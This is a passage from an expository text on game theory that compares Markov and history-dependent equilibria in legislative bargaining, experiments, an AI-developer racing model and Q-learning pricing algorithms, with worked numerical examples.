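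$$\tfrac12 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac14 + 0.9^2\cdot\tfrac18 + \cdots = 0.909,$$

and the values satisfy

$$V = \tfrac12(1 - 0.9V) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9\,U, \qquad V + 2U = 0.909.$$

The solution is $V = 0.421$, so the favoured member gets 0.379 and the proposer keeps 0.621 if the proposal survives. The proposer could prevent all amendments by offering 0.379 to both members, but would then keep only 0.243. The proposer does better by risking an amendment, although this reduces the group's surplus by 9% on average.

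| Rule, with three members and δ = 0.9 | Proposed division | Chance of agreement in the first round | Each member's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, closed | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Unanimity, closed | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Majority, closed, no repeat proposers within a cycle | 0.611, 0.389, 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Majority, open | 0.621, 0.379, 0 | 1/2 | 0.303 |

All three members would therefore choose the closed rule over the open one before knowing who will propose. Britz and Gersbach show that members of larger legislatures can have the same preference. They find longer delays and less equal divisions under the open rule than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who wants to amend a proposal will also vote against it, but such a member may prefer to pass it rather than start again. Because small groups agree sooner and divide more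 equally, Britz and Gersbach suggest that a representative committee could work out a division under the open rule and submit it to the full legislature under a closed one.

The open rule's effect on the division does not require members to be impatient. In the three-member example, the loss from delay disappears as δ approaches 1, but the proposed shares approach 4/7 and 3/7 under the open rule, compared with 2/3 and 1/3 under the closed rule.

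### Patience as bargaining power

In the game of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1 until one accepts the other's offer. Suppose player 1 keeps $x_1$ when proposing and player 2 keeps $x_2$. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting unattractive:

$$x_1 = 1 - \delta_2 x_2, \qquad x_2 = 1 - \delta_1 x_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_1 = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

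If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets $0.1/0.19 = 0.526$ and the responder gets 0.474. A responder who refuses will get 0.526 next period, which is worth 0.474 today, so the responder gains nothing by refusing. If the proposer asks for more, the responder refuses and the proposer gets 0.474 next period, which is worth 0.426 today.

If the responder's factor falls to 0.5, the first proposer gets $0.5/0.55 = 0.909$. If the impatient player proposes first, that player gets only 0.182. Patience matters much more here than the right to go first. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the advantage of going first vanishes, but the effect of patience remains. With interest rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, player 1's share approaches $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$. For rates that correspond to factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per original period, the limit is 0.868.

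Under majority rule, patience can instead lower a member's expected share. If two members in the closed-rule game have a discount factor of 0.9 and the third has one of 0.5, the patient members expect 0.323 each in the stationary equilibrium and the impatient member expects 0.355. The impatient member will vote for a proposal that gives them $0.5 \times 0.355 = 0.177$, while a patient member requires 0.290, so both patient members choose the impatient one as their partner. The impatient member expects more overall because being part of every deal outweighs the smaller share received for each vote.

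Under unanimity, a proposal needs every member's vote, so being willing to accept a smaller share no longer makes a member more likely to be included in a coalition. Each member's expected payoff is proportional to $1/(1-\delta_i)$, which gives 0.455 to each patient member and 0.091 to the impatient one. The patient members prefer unanimity and the impatient member prefers majority rule, whereas equally patient members had no reason to prefer either rule.

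Comparing rules requires a single prediction for each one. Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved that stationary equilibrium payoffs are unique whenever agreement needs less than unanimous consent, even if members differ in patience and in their chances to propose. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining*, consider more general rules about which coalitions can pass a proposal. Equilibrium strategies can still differ when payoffs are unique. In the three-member game, for example, each member could always choose the next one in a fixed rotation as a partner, and everyone would still expect 1/3.

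Eraslan also showed that, with a common discount factor, a member's payoff never falls when that member's chance to propose rises. The payoff may stay the same, however. If one of three members proposes with probability 0.4 and the others with 0.3 each, all three still expect 1/3 at δ = 0.9, because the others choose the frequent proposer as a partner less often. At probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the others never choose the frequent proposer, but that member's expected payoff rises to 0.355.

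Eraslan similarly states that, when members have equal chances to propose, a member's payoff never falls as that member's discount factor rises. The majority example contradicts this, because raising the impatient member's discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers that member's expected payoff from 0.355 to 0.333. The uniqueness theorem still holds, and it implies that no other stationary equilibrium of the example could make the claim true.

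### When waiting is worthwhile

Delay was pure waste under the open rule, but it can be efficient. In *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995), the size of the surplus and the order of moves follow a Markov process, and agreement must be unanimous. A follow-up paper, *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (Merlo and Wilson, 1997), shows that if players have a common discount factor and can divide the surplus in any way, the stationary subgame-perfect payoff is unique and efficient, even when the players delay agreement.

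Suppose that three members can divide 1 today. As long as they wait, the surplus has a probability of 1/2 each period of growing to 1.5, where it then stays. With δ = 0.9, the plan to wait for growth has a total value $W$ that satisfies

$$W = 0.9\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1.5 + \tfrac12 W\right), \quad\text{so}\quad W = 1.227.$$

Waiting is therefore better for the group than dividing 1 immediately, and it is worth 0.409 to each member. Under unanimity, a proposer who settled now would have to give 0.409 to each of the other two members and would keep only 0.182, so the proposer prefers to wait.

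Under majority rule, the same proposer would give one partner 0.409 and keep 0.591, so waiting is not an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Once members expect immediate agreement, the proposer can win a vote by offering only $0.9(\tfrac12\cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.333) = 0.375$. The proposer keeps 0.625, and each member's expected payoff is 0.333 instead of 0.409. A unanimity proposer has to compensate everyone for giving up the chance of growth, and so takes into account the whole loss from settling early, while a majority proposer can ignore the excluded member's loss.

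### What does the Markov restriction remove?

Rubinstein's outcome does not depend on the Markov restriction. With a common δ, let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest payoffs that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, including those in which strategies depend on the whole history. A responder accepts anything above $\delta M$, so $m \ge 1 - \delta M$, and rejects anything below $\delta m$, so $M \le 1 - \delta m$. Subtracting gives $M - m \le \delta(M-m)$, which is possible only if $M = m$. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that this uniqueness can fail if the players also play another game in each period of disagreement, because they can use their behaviour in that game to reward or punish each other.

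In Baron and Ferejohn's closed-rule game, history-dependent strategies can support *any* division of the surplus if there are at least five members and

$$\frac{n+2}{2(n-1)} < \delta < 1,$$

conditions set out in the study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016). The lower bound is 0.875 for five members and 0.75 for seven, and it approaches 1/2 as the legislature grows. Five members with δ = 0.9 therefore qualify. In the symmetric stationary equilibrium, their proposer keeps 0.64 and pays 0.18 to each of two partners. But suppose they want to give everything to member 1, whoever proposes. The following strategies support this division:

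1. Whoever chance picks proposes to give everything to member 1, and everybody votes for it. If the proposal fails, the next proposer makes it again, so a member who gets nothing cannot gain by voting against it.
2. Suppose member 2 proposes instead to keep 0.4 and give 0.2 each to members 3, 4 and 5. Those three reject the proposal.
3. The next proposer offers 1/3 to each of the three and nothing to member 2. This is worth 0.3 to them in the previous round, so they were right to reject 0.2.
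4. A proposer who departs from this punishment becomes the next one to be punished, in the same way.

Member 2 gets nothing by deviating and so has no reason to. A more generous deviation doesn't help, because if member 2 offers 1/4 to each of the other four, any three of them can still expect 0.3 each by rejecting.

The theorem does not extend to the three-member game because a proposer there can always secure almost 0.1. A member who is offered more than 0.9 accepts whatever others promise, since even the entire surplus would be worth only 0.9 a round later. That one vote is enough to pass the proposal with three members, but with five the proposer would need two such votes and would have to offer more than 1.8 in total.

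*Baron Ferejohn (1989)* raises two objections to the punishments. First, they require every member to know the complete history, which is implausible if δ reflects the chance of re-election and new members keep arriving. Second, some members are indifferent about carrying them out. Member 2, for instance, gets nothing whether they obey or deviate. Baron and Ferejohn therefore turned to stationary equilibria. Their case applies the more general arguments for the Markov restriction, and it is weaker for a small body with stable membership and good minutes.

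That restriction is unnecessary when the legislature has only two sessions. If members get nothing when the second session ends without agreement, whoever proposes in that session keeps everything. Each member expects $1/n$ from the second session, so the first proposer offers $\delta/n$ to just enough partners to pass the proposal, as in the stationary equilibrium of the infinite game.

### A recent comparison of Markov and history-dependent play

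History-dependent strategies do not always make such a large difference. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms, such as AI developers, that continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities, at speeds from 0 to 1. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and this risk does not fall as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α > β. Both firms discount at rate $r$.

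The two main plans are *racing*, in which both firms always develop at full speed, and *pacing*, in which firms that are level at the threshold advance with it and take no risk. Away from that point, the pacing strategy tells a firm that has fallen behind to race, while the leader chooses its best response. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing by an *effective hazard* λ, the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual risk. Per unit of current profit, the two plans are worth

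$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \ \text{ for pacing}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda} \ \text{ for racing}.$$

If both firms slow from full speed to $g$, each gives up profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. A firm that slows alone gives up $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. These two costs separate the Markov perfect equilibria into three cases:

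| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Equilibrium | No equilibrium paces forever from a tie at the threshold |
| Between the two costs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

With α = 2, β = 1, $r = 3$ and $g = 1/2$, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345, but racing remains an equilibrium because neither firm can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone. The resource game has the same structure, with conservation in place of pacing.

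If the firms can condition their actions on the whole history, they can try to sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure. The threat is credible if the disaster rate never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, and it then sustains pacing exactly when $P \ge R$. Pacing is already a Markov perfect equilibrium under that same condition, so the Markov restriction doesn't affect whether the firms can pace forever.

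Suppose the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, lies between the two cut-offs and satisfies $r + \lambda < \alpha$, as with $r = 1.2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$ in the example. Fudenberg and Koh then construct a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives both firms higher payoffs than pacing does. The firms take turns at risky development, and each can count on a later turn. An analyst who looked only at the pacing equilibrium would underestimate the payoffs the firms could achieve and miss an equilibrium in which they accept some risk of disaster.

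Other results cover every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the hazard is below the lower cut-off and

$$r + \lambda > \frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha-\beta},$$

firms that start level at the threshold always race, whatever threats or promises they make. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, and under this condition no other course of play gives the two firms as much in total. If instead $r > \alpha$ and $g > 1/2$, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. In that argument, a firm can pause and rely on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster, which guarantees the firm a minimum payoff in every equilibrium.

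In this model, a disclosure rule that made firms' internal progress visible sooner could make joint pacing an equilibrium. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag $L$, when the rival deploys its technology. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival reacts. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the other numbers above, joint pacing is a Nash equilibrium only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. Racing would remain an equilibrium at any lag.

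These results rely on a convention about continuous time, where strategies may not determine a unique path of play. Fudenberg and Koh define each firm's payoff from a strategy profile as its payoff on the path it likes best among those consistent with the profile. In equilibrium, they require a single path to give both firms these payoffs.

### What may an analyst claim?

An analyst who finds a Markov perfect equilibrium under a rule can claim that its outcome is possible under that rule. If a theorem like Eraslan's applies, the analyst can also claim that every stationary equilibrium gives the same payoffs. The comparison between open and closed rules supports a narrower claim, because Britz and Gersbach consider only relatively simple stationary strategies that treat the other members anonymously.

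Neither kind of result shows that a rule *causes* a certain division, or that players cannot do better under it. With five members and δ = 0.9, the claim that "majority rule gives the proposer 64%" depends on an assumption about behaviour as well as on the rule, since the proposer can also get nothing under the same rule. Likewise, the growing-surplus example shows that unanimity beats majority rule in stationary play, but not whether members under majority rule could sustain waiting by punishing those who propose to settle early.

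To claim that one rule is better than another in *every* equilibrium, one must show that the worst equilibrium under the first is better than the best under the second. Payoff guarantees are often the most practical way to do this, because they hold whatever the other players' strategies depend on. In the three-member game, for example, a proposer can secure a share of almost 0.1 under majority rule. This is far below the 0.7 of the stationary equilibrium, but it holds even if players respond to the past. The proposer cannot secure this share in the same way under unanimity, because both other members must agree.

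## Do people and learning algorithms play this way?

In laboratory experiments, Markov predictions tend to be accurate in games with many states and actions, but inaccurate in small games where two people can easily recognise and punish a defection. Pricing algorithms can also respond to past prices that no longer affect profits, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with punishment.

### Discounting with a die

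A laboratory game can't go on forever, so experimenters treat δ as the probability that the game continues. After each period they roll a die to decide whether there will be another. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four periods on average. The same roll ends the game for everyone in a group, so all players have the same δ.

If a random roll ends a game with probability 0.25 after each period, a quarter of games last only one period, which leaves little to analyse. In *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, Vespa and Wilson (2019) therefore had subjects play at least five periods and told them only then whether an earlier roll had ended the game. Payoffs after the ending roll did not count, so the payoff from period $t$ counted with probability $0.75^{t-1}$. This reproduces the discounted sum only for risk-neutral subjects. Vespa and Wilson cite an earlier experiment that found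 no significant difference in behaviour between this payment scheme and one that does not require risk neutrality.

Subjects must also be able to use the history, or the experiment cannot show that they ignore it. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) displayed the payoff from every possible state as a curve on the screen and, after each period, showed subjects what each group member had done.

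### Investing in a public good

In their experiment, groups of three or five people build up a stock $g$ of a public good, such as a road network, which never wears out. Each period, every member divides an endowment between private consumption, worth 1 per unit, and investment in the stock, which gives each member $4\sqrt{g}$ per period. Members can also withdraw part of the stock and consume it if investment is *reversible*, but not if it is *irreversible*.

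We can find the Markov predictions by asking when one more unit stops being worthwhile. The unit costs 1 and raises the investor's payoff by $2/\sqrt{g}$ in each period that it stays in the stock. If investment is reversible, the group withdraws any excess next period and shares it equally. With three members and δ = 0.75, the stock therefore settles where

$$1 = \frac{2}{\sqrt g} + \frac{0.75}{3}, \quad\text{so}\quad g = 7.11.$$

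If investment is irreversible, the unit yields its benefit forever, which multiplies the benefit by $1/(1-0.75) = 4$. The condition becomes $1 = 8/\sqrt g$, and the stock approaches 64. A planner would also count the benefit to the other two members and build up a stock of 576.

Groups do better with irreversible investment in the Markov equilibrium, but with reversible investment in the best history-dependent equilibrium. When investment is reversible, a group can threaten to run down the stock after any deviation, and groups of three can sustain a stock of 520 this way. When investment is irreversible, the threat is weaker, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the efficient path.

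Battaglini and colleagues ran this comparison with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia, who each played ten games. The table shows the stock after about ten periods.

| Investment | Group size | Markov prediction | Observed median | Efficient path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 3 | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Reversible | 5 | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| Irreversible | 3 | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| Irreversible | 5 | 42 | 350 | 800 |

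The Markov equilibrium correctly predicts which kind of investment leads to a larger stock, and its prediction is close to the observed level when investment is reversible. When investment is irreversible, the observed stock is seven or eight times the prediction. In both versions, subjects invested more in the early periods than the equilibrium predicts. Groups with reversible investment later withdrew most of the excess, while the others could not and kept investing even after the stock had passed 64, when the equilibrium calls for no investment. Subjects with irreversible investment also accumulated more in later games than in earlier ones, so experience didn't correct the overinvestment.

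Past behaviour also mattered beyond its effect on the stock. For a given stock, subjects invested more if their group had invested more in the previous period, and less if individual investments had varied widely. This is consistent with rewards and punishments, although people who imitate their group would also invest more after others had done so.

Battaglini and colleagues also ran the auxiliary game as a separate experiment. Another 54 subjects played one-period games in which they received today's payoff plus the discounted continuation value from the Markov equilibrium with reversible investment. There was no later period, so nobody could reward or punish anyone. If subjects in the full game responded only to the stock, they should have invested the same amounts as these subjects. In groups of five, investment was significantly higher in the full game at only one of eight starting stocks.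 In groups of three, it was higher at four, mainly the largest, which few groups ever reached. The Markov equilibrium therefore describes most behaviour in the reversible game quite well, but this test did not cover the irreversible game, where the equilibrium's predictions were furthest off.

### Sharing a resource

Experiments on resource extraction give similar results. In Vespa (2020), *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, subjects found it difficult to cooperate even though history-dependent strategies could support efficient extraction. The most common behaviour fitted equilibrium Markov strategies, but subjects used these strategies less as the gains from cooperation grew.

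A game may have several Markov equilibria, so the concept can describe play well without predicting it precisely. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of subjects extracted a renewable resource in continuous time, in a game with multiple equilibria. Different pairs settled at different resource levels, and their strategies contained only some elements of equilibrium strategies. Simple rules of thumb led to resource levels close to the best equilibrium's. Whether subjects extracted aggressively depended on the initial stock, so starting with a healthy stock could improve the outcome.

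### When partners punish each other

Vespa and Wilson studied a much smaller game, in which two players choose each period whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 100 cents in the Low state and 180 in the High state if both cooperate, or 60 and 150 if both defect. Play normally starts in Low, and in one version both players must cooperate to reach High. They then stay there until both defect.

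In this version, the plan "cooperate in Low and defect in High" comes close to being a Markov perfect equilibrium. If both players follow it, the state alternates and each player's average payoff from Low is

$$\tfrac47 \cdot 100 + \tfrac37 \cdot 150 = 121.4.$$

A player who defects once in Low gets 125 immediately and stays in Low, for an average of $\tfrac14 \cdot 125 + \tfrac34 \cdot 121.4 = 122.3$. The plan therefore fails the one-shot test by less than a cent per period. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, both players always defect.

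The same is true in two other versions of the game. In one, a coin toss determines each new state, whatever the players do. In the other, a coin toss determines the first state, which then never changes. Vespa and Wilson ran all three versions with both a lower and a higher temptation to defect in High, and the Markov prediction is the same in all six cases.

History-dependent strategies lead to different predictions. If players cooperate until somebody defects, the threat of permanent defection can support full cooperation in all three versions when the temptation is lower. When the temptation is higher, the threat is enough only if the players' choices determine the state, because players who defect then also lose access to High. The table shows how often the 252 subjects cooperated in the last five of their 15 games.

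| What determines the next state | Lower temptation | Higher temptation |
|---|---|---|
| The players' choices | 63% | 61% |
| A coin toss every period | 56% | 38% |
| It never changes | 60% | 35% |

Cooperation fell sharply in the two versions where the higher temptation makes full cooperation impossible in equilibrium, but it hardly fell in the other version. The Markov equilibrium predicts neither the cooperation nor this difference between the versions.

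Subjects' responses to individual defections are even clearer evidence against Markov play. In the version where choices determine the state, some subjects reached High after mutual cooperation and then cooperated there. They stayed in High the next period whether or not their partner defected, so a Markov strategy requires the same behaviour in both cases. With the lower temptation, 96% of these subjects cooperated again if their partner had cooperated, but 24% did if their partner had defected.

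Vespa and Wilson also compared how well different strategies matched subjects' choices over the first five periods. Always defecting matched 48% on average, less than the 50% expected from random choice. The best-fitting Markov strategy in each treatment matched 62%, and the best history-dependent equilibrium matched 81%. This comparison somewhat favours the history-dependent strategies. Someone who defects in all five periods counts as an 80% match for the rule "cooperate until somebody defects", because the rule also prescribes defection after the first period, even though their behaviour does not depend on history.

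History-dependent equilibrium also fails to explain some of the subjects' behavior. When the state never changes, a game in Low is the same whatever the temptation in High. Yet near the end of the sessions, 55% of pairs cooperated in the first period of such a game when the temptation in High was lower, and only 32% when it was higher. This gap was absent at the start of the sessions. The more games subjects had played in High, the less they cooperated in Low, so they carried lessons from one game to another. Neither history-dependent nor Markov perfect equilibrium allows for this, because both treat each game separately.

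### Where do Markov predictions hold?

Vespa and Wilson point out that Markov strategies approximate behaviour well in several experiments with relatively many states. In one of these, by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey in 2012, groups bargained over public investment under different voting rules. This gives some support to using stationary equilibria in the previous section's bargaining models. But the support is not general, because Vespa and Wilson also cite a bargaining experiment by Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman in which history-dependent play emerged under some conditions.

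Complexity is one possible explanation. Two players with two actions each can easily tell what counts as a defection and how to respond. When members of a group can each invest any amount, they have to agree on how much is enough, and they cannot punish one person without hurting the others. Battaglini and colleagues note that in Vespa's resource experiments, cooperation could succeed with two actions but failed with three.

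The source of the conflict between players also affects how they play. Subjects in Vespa and Wilson (2017), *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, tended to cooperate conditionally. In an earlier version of that work, more subjects responded only to the state when Vespa and Wilson removed some of the ways in which one player's choices affected the other. A richer set of states that players could influence had the same effect. Adding a little random noise to the state did not, so extra states don't always make behaviour Markov.

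For some purposes, the Markov assumption may only need to be approximately right. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2019) had subjects play a simple game in which firms enter and leave a market. They estimated the game's parameters as if subjects were playing a Markov perfect equilibrium, used the estimates to predict behaviour under new conditions, and then ran the experiment under those conditions. In most cases, collusion caused only modest prediction errors. This result is reassuring for economists who use such estimates to evaluate policies, but it comes from one stylised game.

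### Algorithms that remember last period's prices

In 2020 Calvano and co-authors published simulations of firms that set prices with *Q-learning*, a method in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the highest reward. The programs often learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rivals retaliated. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) provides theory for such results.

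A Q-learning firm keeps a table. The entry $Q(s,p)$ is its estimate of the discounted profit from charging $p$ when last period's prices were $s$. After charging $p$ and earning a profit $\pi$, it revises that one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the list of prices that all firms have just charged and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The bracket resembles the revision step for a single decision maker in an earlier section. The difference is that the firm uses the profit it has just earned and learns nothing about the prices it did not charge. It experiments at first, and later always charges the price with the highest entry.

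Once it stops experimenting, the firm has a strategy with one period of memory. Chica and colleagues test whether such strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a procedure adapted from Fink's 1964 existence proof:

1. Calculate each firm's continuation value for every combination of a current state and last period's prices.
2. Check that for each combination, no firm gains by changing its current price when these values apply from next period on.
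3. Check the prices in the opening period, when there are no past prices to respond to.

This is the one-shot test with last period's prices added to the state, so it also covers longer deviations.

For example, suppose two firms each charge a high or a low price in every period, with δ = 0.9. Each earns 10 if both charge high and 6 if both charge low. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 15, and the rival earns 0. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, each firm charges high in the first period and whenever both did so last period, and otherwise charges low. Each firm's value is 100 after both charge high and 60 after anything else. Undercutting once is worth $15 + 0.9 \times 60 = 69$, less than the 100 from charging high. After a low price, charging high alone is worth 54, less than the 60 from charging low. The strategies therefore pass the one-shot deviation test, as they do for any δ of at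 least 5/9.

"Always charge high", which Chica and colleagues call naive collusion, is a Markov strategy but not an equilibrium, because undercutting once is worth $15 + 0.9 \times 100 = 105$, compared with 100 for always charging high. Demand and costs never change in this example, so it has only one payoff-relevant state, and a Markov strategy cannot respond to past prices. The equilibrium strategy that keeps prices high does respond to them, so it is not Markov.

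### High prices without punishment

In the grim trigger equilibrium, each firm responds to last period's prices only because its rival does. Q-learning can also make a firm's price depend on past prices, but for a different reason. The firm's table has a separate row for each list of past prices, and the firm revises each row separately, so it may charge different prices after two histories simply because it has had different experiences with them.

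Suppose the two firms in the example start with zeros throughout their tables, use a learning rate of 0.1 and experiment for two periods. Suppose also that the last prices before they start were not both high. Each firm chooses with equal probability between prices with equal entries, so both charge high in both periods with probability $(1/4)^2 = 1/16$. If they do, each firm's row for two high prices contains an entry of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ for charging high again and 0 for undercutting, so both firms charge high forever. Undercutting would immediately pay 15 instead of 10, but neither firm learns this because neither has tried it after two high prices. Two other rows of each table still contain only zeros, so a firm would choose at random after the prices those rows represent.

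Chica and colleagues prove that such lock-in has positive probability for any finite number of firms and prices. Their lower bound is based on only one path of experimentation, so it doesn't estimate how often lock-in happens. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the guaranteed probability is below 1 in 50,000. The same argument applies to the low price in the example, because that price also yields a positive profit. Whether prices end up high or low can therefore depend on chance during experimentation.

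They also give conditions on the learned table under which firms follow a grim trigger strategy or raise prices step by step after a deviation. These conditions do not hold on the path that produces lock-in, so the result does not show that learning leads to an equilibrium with punishments. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that algorithms have learned to punish each other. Calvano and co-authors test this better by forcing price cuts and observing how rivals respond, but this test can miss high prices that persist without any threat.

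Prices also depend on how the algorithm learns. Chica and colleagues cite simulations by Asker and co-authors in which algorithms that learned only from the prices they charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level, while algorithms that also calculated what other prices would have earned set competitive prices. This fits the lock-in mechanism, since a firm that updated its estimate for undercutting would discover the higher immediate profit.

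### Are remembered prices part of the state?

If we add last period's prices to the state, the grim trigger equilibrium formally becomes Markov perfect, just as the plan to punish extraction became Markov when we split Full into two states. This helps with calculation because the results for finite games then apply.

But the enlarged concept loses most of its power to predict prices. According to Chica and colleagues, Barlo and co-authors showed in 2009 that if players are patient enough, strategies with one period of memory can support any payoff above what players can secure on their own. In our example, the original Markov restriction would have ruled out the high price, but the enlarged one allows both prices and much in between. If we kept adding to the state whatever players turned out to respond to, no behaviour could count as evidence against the Markov assumption. We could describe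 Vespa and Wilson's subjects as Markov players by adding their partner's last action to the state, but that would not have helped us predict that they would punish defections.

The case is different if past prices directly affect current profits, as in Maskin and Tirole's duopoly. Chica and colleagues note that Klein found price cycles among Q-learning firms that take turns setting prices. In that setting, a firm can respond to its rival's last price without violating the original Markov restriction, because that price is still in force.

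A limit on memory can still be a meaningful assumption if the analyst sets it in advance. Data can contradict the claim that prices from two periods ago make no difference once we know last period's prices. Once a program's table stops changing, we can also read the limit from its code. While the program is still learning, however, the claim is false, because every entry in the table depends on earlier experience. Two firms that saw the same prices last period can behave differently if their tables differ. Adding the tables to the state would make the whole process a Markov chain, but it would not make the firms' behavior a Markov perfect equilibrium, since nothing ensures that their prices are best responses to each other.
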